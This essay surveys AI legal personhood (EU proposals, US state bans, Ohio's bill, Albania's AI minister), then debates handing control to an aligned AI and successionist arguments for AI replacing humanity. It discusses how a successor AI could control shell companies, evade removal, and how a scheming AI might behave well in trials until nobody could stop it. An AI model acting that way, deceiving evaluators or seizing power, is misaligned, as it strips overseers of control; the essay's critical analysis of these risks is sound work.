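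*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) separates two reasons for treating something as a legal person, meaning a holder of rights and duties. One is that doing so is useful. A company is a legal person so that it can own assets and pay its debts even as its shareholders change, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River the same kind of status so that human guardians could protect it. The other reason is that the entity is owed recognition because of what it is, as slaves were even when the law classed them as property.

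Humans could take back a status they had granted a machine for convenience much more easily than one it was owed. A legislature that invents a type of company can abolish it. But *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that states only recognise natural persons and do not create them. A government can block someone's access to rights by refusing them a birth certificate, but the person still exists and still has a claim to those rights. If a machine were owed personhood, humans might keep the power to withdraw its rights but would no longer be entitled to use it.

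*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that a cautious government could not start by giving a machine a company-style status and upgrade it if the machine turned out to be conscious, because a company-style status and one based on consciousness are mutually exclusive. That may be right as legal theory, but voters who had spent years with AI systems as their landlords and employers might still find it easier to see them as people.

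Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person today, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now.

### Electronic persons and a robot citizen

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a "specific legal status for robots". The most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they caused. The argument was practical, because someone injured by a robot that had learned its own behaviour might be unable to prove that any human was at fault.

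Chesterman objects that an electronic person might own nothing. The maker of a driverless car could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which has no money. The Parliament had also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which would solve that problem. But insurers already pay on behalf of car owners, so making the car a legal person would add very little.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They wrote that the idea overrated even the most advanced robots and that no existing model of personhood suited them. They argued that a robot with the status of a human would have claims to dignity and pay, while one with the status of a company would need humans to represent and direct it. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that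 AI systems did not need legal personality. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product, so its manufacturer is liable for defects.

The experts' point about capability is out of date, since AI agents now work for long stretches with little supervision. Their point about companies applies even more strongly to a successor, which might have no humans behind it.

Saudi Arabia went further in October 2017, at least in name, when it announced at an investment conference that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. Sophia was a humanoid built by Hanson Robotics, and Chesterman describes it as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. The announcement did not explain what rights or duties this gave Sophia, and the company continued to own, program and exhibit it. In the same year, Tokyo granted online "residency" to a chatbot that played a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman calls these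 gestures publicity stunts. Neither of his two reasons for personhood applies to them, since nobody needed Sophia to be able to own property or seriously argued that it was owed citizenship.

### American laws against AI personhood

Laws that deny personhood to AI have had more legal effect. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve US states with such bills since 2022, four of which have made them law. The table covers those four states and six of the others.

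| State | What the text rules out | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Personhood for AI, animals, parts of the environment and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Legal personhood for AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Any government body granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, animals or the environment | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
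| Tennessee | Counting AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any machine as a "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
| Ohio | Personhood, marriage, property and company office for AI; any finding that AI is conscious | In committee, and unlikely to pass this year |
| Oklahoma | Legal personhood for AI | Passed the House in March 2026, then stalled |
| Missouri | Personhood and marriage for AI, which the bill declares non-sentient | Not enacted |
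| Wisconsin | Marriage and all other legal rights and responsibilities for AI, which the bill declares non-conscious | Not enacted |
| South Carolina and Washington | Personhood for 11 categories of thing, including AI and the weather | Not enacted |

The earliest of these laws had little to do with AI. Idaho's was mainly a response to campaigns for the rights of nature, and AI was almost an afterthought. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give the Snohomish River legal rights, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Fears that digital systems would replace human government prompted North Dakota's law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023).

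Later sponsors had AI itself in mind. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites attempts to put chatbots forward for public office in Wyoming and abroad, and companies that appointed robots as chief executives. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 for the Tennessee measure. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 to 2. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* describes almost no organised opposition to such bills anywhere, and finds that many share nearly identical wording.

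Laws that deny AI legal personhood change little for now because AI systems already have no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a person before a legislature has agreed.

#### What Ohio's bill would do

Ohio's House Bill 469, which would ban AI personhood, is the most detailed of these bills. According to Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, mainly wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying that "the AI did it". Claggett also argues from the religious doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. He chairs the committee considering the bill, which held three hearings in late 2025. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for any AI rules.

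Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. The system's owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused, and its developer would be liable for defects. Owners would have to supervise any system that might affect people's safety, and labelling it "aligned" would not excuse them. These duties would do more for human control than the bill's declaration that AI is not sentient, but they depend on the system having an owner. If a successor copied itself onto computers around the world and worked for nobody, a court would have to look for a defect in the developer's original system.

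The bill's definition of AI covers any software that can simulate humanlike thinking by computation, whether or not people call it superintelligence. On a plain reading, that includes uploaded human minds. Under the bill, a woman who moved her mind onto a computer could not own a house or remain married, and any money she earned would belong to whoever was responsible for running her. This comes close to the slavery that Bryan Caplan predicted for such minds.

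#### Whether the bans are premature

An article in The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or requires a review as the science develops. In the survey of 582 AI researchers, the median respondent saw a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some kind of inner experience within a decade. The article suggests that such laws should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment should trigger a review. It also points to Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which reports on whether government policy takes proper account of animals' welfare.

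The argument is convincing about consciousness, which a legislature can't settle by vote, but weaker about legal rights. The Regulatory Review says the bans close the question permanently, but a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. Granting machines votes or property would be much harder to reverse, so a ban may leave humans with more choices.

A commentary in AI Frontiers responds with Salib and Goldstein's argument that owning property could give an AI a reason to obey the law. It suggests narrower bans, such as those on AI voting or AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. These would cover the powers that most threaten human control and leave room to test limited forms of liability.

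### A company with no human members

Software might get many of the benefits of personhood without any change in the law, by controlling a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to do this in articles published in 2014 and 2015. It uses the limited liability company, a flexible American form of business whose owners are called members:

1. A person forms a company and becomes its only member.
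2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits it to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person puts money into the company and then resigns, so that it has no members.

The program is still not a legal person, but it now directs one that can own property, hire people and sue.

Lawyers disagree about whether software could control a company that has no human members. A widely used model statute dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule, as it can many others. He also suggested that two companies could own each other, so that each always has a member. Lynn LoPucki agreed in 2018 that software could control a company and found this alarming, partly because states compete for company registrations and may be reluctant to ban a profitable kind. Matthew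 Scherer argued the same year that courts would not interpret laws written for human businesses as allowing this.

Scherer is probably right about a company that openly has no members, since a judge would have good reason to find it dissolved. But the loophole may not matter much, because a person could stay on as the only member, follow every instruction from the program, and usually have no personal liability for the company's debts. Some human control would remain, since that person could still stop the program, but a paid stand-in might have little reason to do so.

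AI Frontiers points out that the laws in force don't address whether non-persons may run a company. Ohio's bill would forbid AI managers, but it might not stop a company from following the output of a program that holds no office. The bill's definition of an owner also includes companies, so a company without members could count as the owner of a program it operates. An injured person would then be suing a company that the program controlled.

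A self-redesigning successor would benefit more from controlling a company than today's software would. The company's operating agreement could cover "this program and any later version it approves", which would make each rewrite lawful in advance. A company can also form other companies, often for a filing fee of about $100 each. One program could therefore direct a thousand legal persons, and if a court dissolved one, the program would still have the other 999. A simple defence is to require every company to have a human who is answerable for what it does. British law already requires at least one human director, although the director could be a stand-in.

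### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. He promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. 澎湃新闻's *对话｜请人工智能反腐，这个国家用上“AI部长”能奏效吗？* (2026) describes Diella as the world's first non-human minister. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that it began as a chatbot that the national information agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

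Diella's appointment had a weak legal basis. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and only Albanian citizens are eligible. GeenStijl's *Albanië, van harte! Premier* mentions that many members of parliament objected that a minister had to be a citizen and a human being. The presidential decree on the new government avoided this problem by making Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister". Legally, then, Diella was the prime minister's project, and he was answerable for it.

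Diella is not known to have awarded a contract on its own. The most publicised event involving it came in October 2025, when Rama announced that it was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party. These were copies of a sort, but the government was making them, not Diella.

In December 2025 prosecutors had the head of the information agency placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The agency was still under investigation when Diella completed its first year, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called the system a smokescreen for embezzlement. Rama was still defending Diella at the United Nations in September 2026, where he called it an "instrument" of AI, created to make public services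 more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

The investigation exposes the weakness in Rama's argument that a machine can't be bribed, though it doesn't prove that Diella made any corrupt decision. The people who build the machine, choose its data and carry out its decisions can still be bribed, and they are harder for voters to identify than a minister. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. In Diella's case, the government had some control because it could change the chatbot's instructions or switch it off. The public had much less, because a chatbot can't be sent to prison for corruption as a minister can.

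### Whether human law would stay sovereign

Chesterman worries that superintelligence might leave humans unable to decide who counts as a person. Licences, damages and fines work only if a state can compel obedience, but a superintelligence might foresee each attempt to restrain it or persuade officials not to try.

He sets out four ways for the law to respond:

- States could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, as the American laws do.
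- They could make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines, with international inspections.
- They could let AI systems act for humans but never in their own name. American law already accepts contracts made by automated agents without treating the agents as persons.
- They could agree on an international charter so that one country's decision to recognise AI, or refuse to, did not disrupt the law elsewhere.

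Only the ban on creating such machines would directly limit any of the abilities that make a successor hard to control, and Chesterman doubts that it would stop the technology from spreading. Allowing AI to act only on behalf of humans is the most practical choice for present systems, because someone remains responsible for what they do. That arrangement would fail once a successor stopped taking instructions from anyone.

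Chesterman suggests that personhood might one day help humans and conscious machines live together, but he does not think it would make a superintelligence governable. Comparing a successor with a company supports him. A company begins to exist when the state registers it and ceases to exist when the state strikes it off. If a court cancelled a successor's legal personality, the successor would lose its right to own property and sue, but it would keep its intelligence, its copies and any machines it controlled, and the court would still need someone able to take those away.

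## Handing control to an aligned AI

If no court could take power away from a successor, people would have to hope that the successor used it well. Some people who work on AI safety go further. They think that if an AI were aligned, so that its goals matched what people value, humans might do best to put it in charge deliberately, which they call a handover. In late 2026 the idea set off a public dispute that drew in the heads of the largest AI companies.

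### Serving human interests or replacing them

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, defended the idea of handing control to an aligned AI in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He separates two views that critics often confuse, as *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) explains. Successionists want AI to rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists, whose view Alexander finds plausible, put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best.

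He treats government as a service, which people might automate as they have automated others. If a machine could plan a city's water supply better than any official, residents would lose something by keeping the official in charge. But customers of most services can switch suppliers, as a passenger who dislikes robot taxis can take the bus, while a government can use force against people who try to leave it. How people could remove a bad AI government therefore matters at least as much as how well a good one would perform.

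### Five versions of a handover

Alexander's essay gives five versions of a handover, which Parekh places on a scale from today's human rule to complete rule by AI. Each version's name refers to a familiar kind of authority. The table shows what humans would keep if each AI had the powers of its namesake.

| Version | Namesake | What humans would still decide | Whether they could take power back |
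|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The Turkish army, as guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded | Ordinary laws and policies | Only within limits that the AI enforces |
| President Claude | An elected head of government | Laws, budgets and who holds the office | Yes, by election or impeachment, if the AI accepts the result |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature | Perhaps which AIs sit in it and whom each represents | Only if they kept a right to dissolve it |
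| Night Watchman | The minimal state, which prevents violence, theft and fraud | Almost everything else | Probably not, since the AI would have to stop anyone who tried to disarm it |
| God | An all-powerful deity | The original instruction | Only if the AI chose to return it |

The Turkish army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. It returned power to civilians both times, but the constitution from the second coup is still in force. A guardian that seldom governs can therefore still set the basic rules. Plan A's "sovereignty layer" is a similar arrangement. Turkish politicians eventually brought the army under control, partly by prosecuting and replacing its officers. That would be much harder with an AI guardian that never retired and could fill any vacancy with a copy of itself.

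The members of a parliament of AIs could check one another only if they had different faults. Suppose each of five members has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that a majority of members are flawed is about 0.9%. If all five come from one base model and share its flaws, the chance is 10%. Experiments in which a fondness for owls passed between models with a common base suggest that the members should come from different developers.

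The Night Watchman would make far fewer decisions than President Claude but would be harder to remove, so the number of decisions an AI makes is a poor guide to how much control humans have lost. Voters who could actually dismiss an AI president would keep a good deal of control, even if it ran most of the economy.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reads Alexander as favouring the last version. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would consider telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit", which might be the last political decision humans ever made.

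### A consensus that few people chose

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, recounts in an essay what someone who builds AI at a large company told her. Rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could not see where else humanity would go after superintelligence, and he thought AI rule much better than everyone dying.

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her figure comes from conversations, not a survey, and seems to combine people who would welcome a handover with people only resigned to one. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats it as the share who support handover, which overstates the enthusiasm Teslo found.

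Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience in October that people share it because they feel AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he "despises" the consensus and wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities. He published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stating that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

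Ball's evidence is that people have kept their place longer than believers in the consensus would have expected. He argues that if they had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment. This is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen when AI can do nearly everything better than people, including running a company. Ball concedes that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

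Others expect a handover whether or not anyone wants it, also mainly because of competition. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observed that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades. Organisations therefore give more and more of themselves over to AI. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that a transfer of "key decision-making across global society" to machines may be near. If the transfer happened through thousands of separate business decisions, as in gradual disempowerment, no one would have decided whether to hand over power.

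### What the companies say

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Similarly, they argue, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical.

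Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even where they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. An old Anthropic slide disclosed in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

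Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he believes no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

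Not everyone believed the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh, for example, lists the co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff". But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the denial with Amodei's public statements and found them consistent. In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

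Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, since none of the quoted remarks calls for an AI government. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is harder to defend. Deciding how an economy rewards people is a large part of what governments do, so an AI that did it would be governing even if it held no office. Amodei offered an economy run this way only as a possibility, and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values, but it would still be a form of the AI government he now says he opposes.

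Anthropic has taken a more cautious position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour the company tries to train into the model. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it regards giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid that step for now wherever possible. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic can revise these commitments, and they do not rule out handing over control later.

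OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Meta's Alexandr Wang has also rejected a handover. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The complaint seems partly fair, because these companies all sell systems that take over more and more human work. Five days later, OpenAI published a proposed limit on superintelligence, which would be a real difference if the company said where the limit was.

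### Whether even a perfect ruler would be acceptable

Some objections to a handover would apply even if the AI had no faults. Teslo imagines people living comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or where most of humanity would have consented to such an arrangement. Amodei similarly compares a handover to autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently.

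A defender of handover could answer that an aligned AI would care about self-government because people do. It might leave most decisions to them and step in only to prevent disasters. A town could then vote on where to build its school, and the AI would respect the result.

But the vote would count only because the AI allowed it to. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Someone who values democracy mainly for its results could accept a kind AI ruler if the results were better, but someone who agrees with Pettit could not accept one, however good it was.

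In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist and AI safety researcher Boaz Barak rejects a benevolent AI dictator for a more practical reason. He argues that the United States has lasted 250 years thanks to checks and balances, without needing its presidents to be saints or geniuses. He does not think a model's personality, however good, can replace a democratic process. He adds that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies, to justify taking away freedoms that people later wished they had kept.

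Consent would be difficult to obtain. A referendum could show that most living voters wanted a handover, but an irrevocable handover would also bind people not yet born. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines. If companies built a superintelligence first and asked afterwards, many voters might choose a handover because, like Teslo's acquaintance, they saw no other way to survive.

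### How anyone could know that an AI is aligned

Alexander's case for the "God" version applies only once people have determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever determine that. The comparison with self-driving cars helps show why it would be hard.

If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet of driverless cars would need to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A large company can do that, and it can recall the cars if they turn out to be dangerous.

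People would need about 300 handovers without a betrayal to show in the same way that an AI ruler had less than a 1% chance of betraying them, and there is only one world to hand over. They could try smaller trials instead, such as letting an AI run a town's budget or a port. But a scheming AI would have a reason to behave well in those trials, because it would lose its chance to control the world if it misbehaved.

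Let *s* be the chance that the AI is scheming, as people judge it beforehand, and let *q* be the chance that a schemer would behave well in any one trial. If an honest AI always behaves well, then after *n* trials without trouble,

chance that it is scheming = *s* *q*ⁿ / (*s* *q*ⁿ + 1 − *s*)

Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that an AI is a schemer, meaning that it only pretends to be aligned. If a schemer would slip up in one trial out of a hundred, 300 clean trials lower that chance to 1.2%. If a schemer would behave well until nobody could stop it, the chance stays at 20% however many trials people run. The second case is more likely if the AI can recognise when it is being tested.

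People would therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the AI choosing to reveal itself. Evaluators could watch a model during training, before it learned to hide. Researchers could also build deliberately misaligned models, as Plan A suggests, and test whether their methods detect the faults. Finding every planted fault in hundreds of models would be much stronger evidence than good behaviour in a port. It would still leave some doubt about kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant, especially in an AI cleverer than the models studied.

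Anthropic gives a related reason in Claude's constitution for wanting human oversight. Training is imperfect, so a model could end up with mistaken values without knowing it. Such a model would sincerely report that it was aligned, so a search for deception would find none.

### Whether it would stay aligned

In theory, a perfectly rational AI that was aligned at the handover would stay aligned, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its present ones. An aligned AI might also delay redesigning itself until it was sure of the result. Without rivals, it could wait for decades, whereas a company racing its competitors could not. This is the best argument for giving one AI a great deal of power rather than a little.

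The same theory implies that a mistake in the AI's initial goals would be permanent. Even with the right goals, the AI might hold people to what they wanted at the handover, unless one of those goals was to let them change their minds. Telling the AI to arrange the world as it sees fit does not give it that goal.

Real systems are not perfectly rational, and there would be many redesigns. People who were satisfied that the first version was aligned would have to rely on it to approve the second, and on the second to approve the third. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes that AI developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it. If an AI ruler redesigned itself every week and a thorough check took 90 days, it would replace itself about a dozen times before people finished checking one version.

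Copies and new hardware would add to the work of checking the AI. A check of one copy would not cover another that had since edited itself, and moving the same program to a new kind of chip could change how it behaved. An aligned AI ruler could agree to keep its copies identical and its hardware fixed between checks. But the agreement would be most needed if the AI had gone wrong, and the AI would then be least likely to keep it.

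### Taking power back

People would need much less certainty to hand over control if they could take it back. Suppose redesigns go wrong once a century on average, and people take a year to notice and restore the previous version. They would then be badly governed about 1% of the time. If they could not restore that version, the first failure would last indefinitely.

Writing a right of reversal into a constitution would not be enough. Ball's blog post *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) opens with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" could hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Roman history suggests that the right would also depend on who controls the army. For about three centuries, Rome occasionally gave one man near-absolute power for up to six months, and these dictators stepped down. But in 82 BC Sulla, who had captured the city with an army loyal to him,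 became dictator with no time limit.

People who wanted to be able to dismiss an AI would likewise have to keep control of something it needed, such as the power stations or the chip factories. This would work only until the AI could build its own. They would also have to be able to manage without the AI, and after 50 years of AI government, few people might still know how to run a power grid or a court.

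McKee treats control as something people give away gradually, each time they delegate. By his definition, an organisation has control only if somebody can notice that something is badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo what it did, and would suffer personally for keeping quiet. He would count a way of halting the system only if someone has used or tested it. A country with an AI government could test its own by running its grid and hospitals without the AI for a week every year. The drills would be expensive, and if patients died during them, voters might well ask to end them.

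Zhou (2026) describes two small examples of the same dependence in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. He sat through a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written, and he watched a friend use Claude to set a record for a computer-played run of a video game the friend had never run. Little harm was done, but the speaker and the friend weren't learning to do these things without Claude.

The right of reversal could also defeat the purpose of the handover. In Plan A, the AI holds final authority over nuclear weapons so that a president who attempts a coup cannot use them. That protection would fail if the president could dismiss the AI. The AI would therefore have to judge whether a decision to take power back really came from the public, and obey only if it did. It could demand strong proof, such as large majorities in two elections a year apart. But an AI that had gone wrong could declare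 both elections fraudulent, and people would have no higher authority to appeal to.

Humans could let a separate body, such as a court with human judges and its own guards, make that judgement and switch the AI off. They would have to trust the court not to join a coup. This is the ordinary problem of dividing power among people, which countries have at least some experience of solving. President Claude and the Kemalist AI could operate under such a court, but the Night Watchman and God could not, because either would be able to overrule it.

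### If the alternatives are worse

Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but he has found no good plan for avoiding one in a world with superintelligence. Apart from not building superintelligent AI, the alternatives he knows of either involve something worse or are too unstable to last. He thinks that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no alternative except talk of democracy and the hope that wiser AIs will help them find one.

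As an alternative, Barak proposes using AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems, and keeping aligned ones far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become dangerous. Humans would stay in charge throughout. In Mowshowitz's account, Barak accepts that people will lose control on the present course and that his plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, which he does not know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz admires the attempt but counts it as further evidence that nobody has a plan.

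His own choice has the weakness he finds in the others. Keeping everyone from building superintelligence would require something like the international halt that Scher and colleagues propose, and such a halt could also collapse. People would then be back in a race, probably with better chips and algorithms, but they could still try something else, which they could not do if an irrevocable handover went wrong. That difference is a strong reason to try delay first, even for someone who expects to hand over power eventually.

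Alexander could accept much of this, since Plan A calls for years of delay and research before a partial handover. He and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about what should happen if the research seems to succeed. By then, the people deciding would have better evidence about alignment than anyone has now, but they would have spent years relying on AI to produce and explain that evidence.

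## The case for letting successors replace humanity

Alexander would hand power to an aligned AI for people's benefit, whereas successionists put the successor first, and some would accept human extinction. Sigal Samuel attended a successionist symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 and reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. A researcher from one major AI company told her he would not mind if no humans survived. He said that because AI systems had learned from human writing, the human spirit would in some sense live on.

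Successionists make at least four arguments, which need separate answers. For example, whether replacement is inevitable is a different question from whether it would be good.

### Whether replacement is inevitable

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps:

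1. No organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps.

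The argument depends most on the first step, since people who could act together could also decide not to take the third. Humanity has no single authority, but people can hold back one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while disagreeing about much else. A halt to superintelligence would be much harder to enforce and might well collapse, but nobody can be as sure of that political forecast as Sutton is.

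The fourth step also omits the possibility that a very intelligent AI might gain resources on behalf of people, as a fund manager does for pensioners. Humans would lose their place only if the AI kept what it gained. The word "eventually" gives no date either, and someone who expects succession within 500 years still has good reason to care whether it happens within five.

### From "will happen" to "should happen"

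In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, "in which case" people should welcome it with courage and pride. But people needn't welcome something just because it is inevitable. Death is inevitable, and doctors still treat the sick. As David Hume pointed out, a conclusion about what ought to happen needs a premise about what is good, which a prediction doesn't contain.

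Sutton told Patel that the history of the universe has four great stages: dust, stars, planets that give rise to life, and now designed entities. In his view, people can have children without understanding how a mind works, but designers understand what they make and can improve it. He thinks humans should be proud of starting the fourth stage.

That might be something to be proud of, but it doesn't describe present AI very well. Developers still can't reliably predict how a model they have trained will behave in a new situation, so by Sutton's distinction, making a model is still rather like having a child.

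Sutton also thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship would offer little reassurance, because the Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world as it is, that humanity's record is poor, and that people should not feel entitled to the future because they were here first. But he added that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view, because people can't volunteer for a succession that will happen whether or not they want it.

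### A successor worth more than humanity

Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, argues for replacement even if people could prevent it. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should want it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and have autopoiesis, the ability to maintain and rebuild itself, which Faggella extends to include gaining new powers.

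Vox reported that at the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine.

Faggella only has to assume that value adds up in the same way whoever has it, so that a large enough gain for successors outweighs anything humans lose. He doesn't have to claim that humans are worthless. Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This reply is less decisive than it sounds, because conscious successors could also be valuable to themselves.

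A better reply accepts the addition. Creating successors and removing humans are separate acts, and nearly all the gain comes from the first. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if humans kept the Sun and successors took the rest, the successors would give up about a hundred-billionth of the stars. Faggella's argument supports replacement only if even that is too much to leave to people. A strict maximiser of total value would say it is, which I think counts against strict maximising.

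In practice, successors might not respect the boundary, and humans living on a 0.01% share of a digital economy would face the same risk.

### The danger of maximising one measure

Ranking a successor above humans requires a criterion. Faggella's is "potentia", meaning all the powers by which a thing survives and acts. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development, bases his on thermodynamics. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes a passage in which Verdon writes that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that his movement aims to help this process along.

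The Sun scores far higher than civilisation by that measure, since it gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Complexity is no better as a measure. One standard definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that can produce a given text. A long string of random letters scores higher than a novel of the same length, because no short program can produce the string.

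Happiness and intelligence seem safer, but perhaps only because nobody has defined them exactly. An AI that maximised a formula for happiness would pursue whatever the formula contained and sacrifice whatever its makers had left out. Potentia is vague enough to escape such counterexamples, but too vague for people to use it to tell whether a particular machine had qualified.

### Whether the successor would feel anything

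If the successor were not conscious, replacing humanity with it would put out the flame Faggella wants to preserve. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

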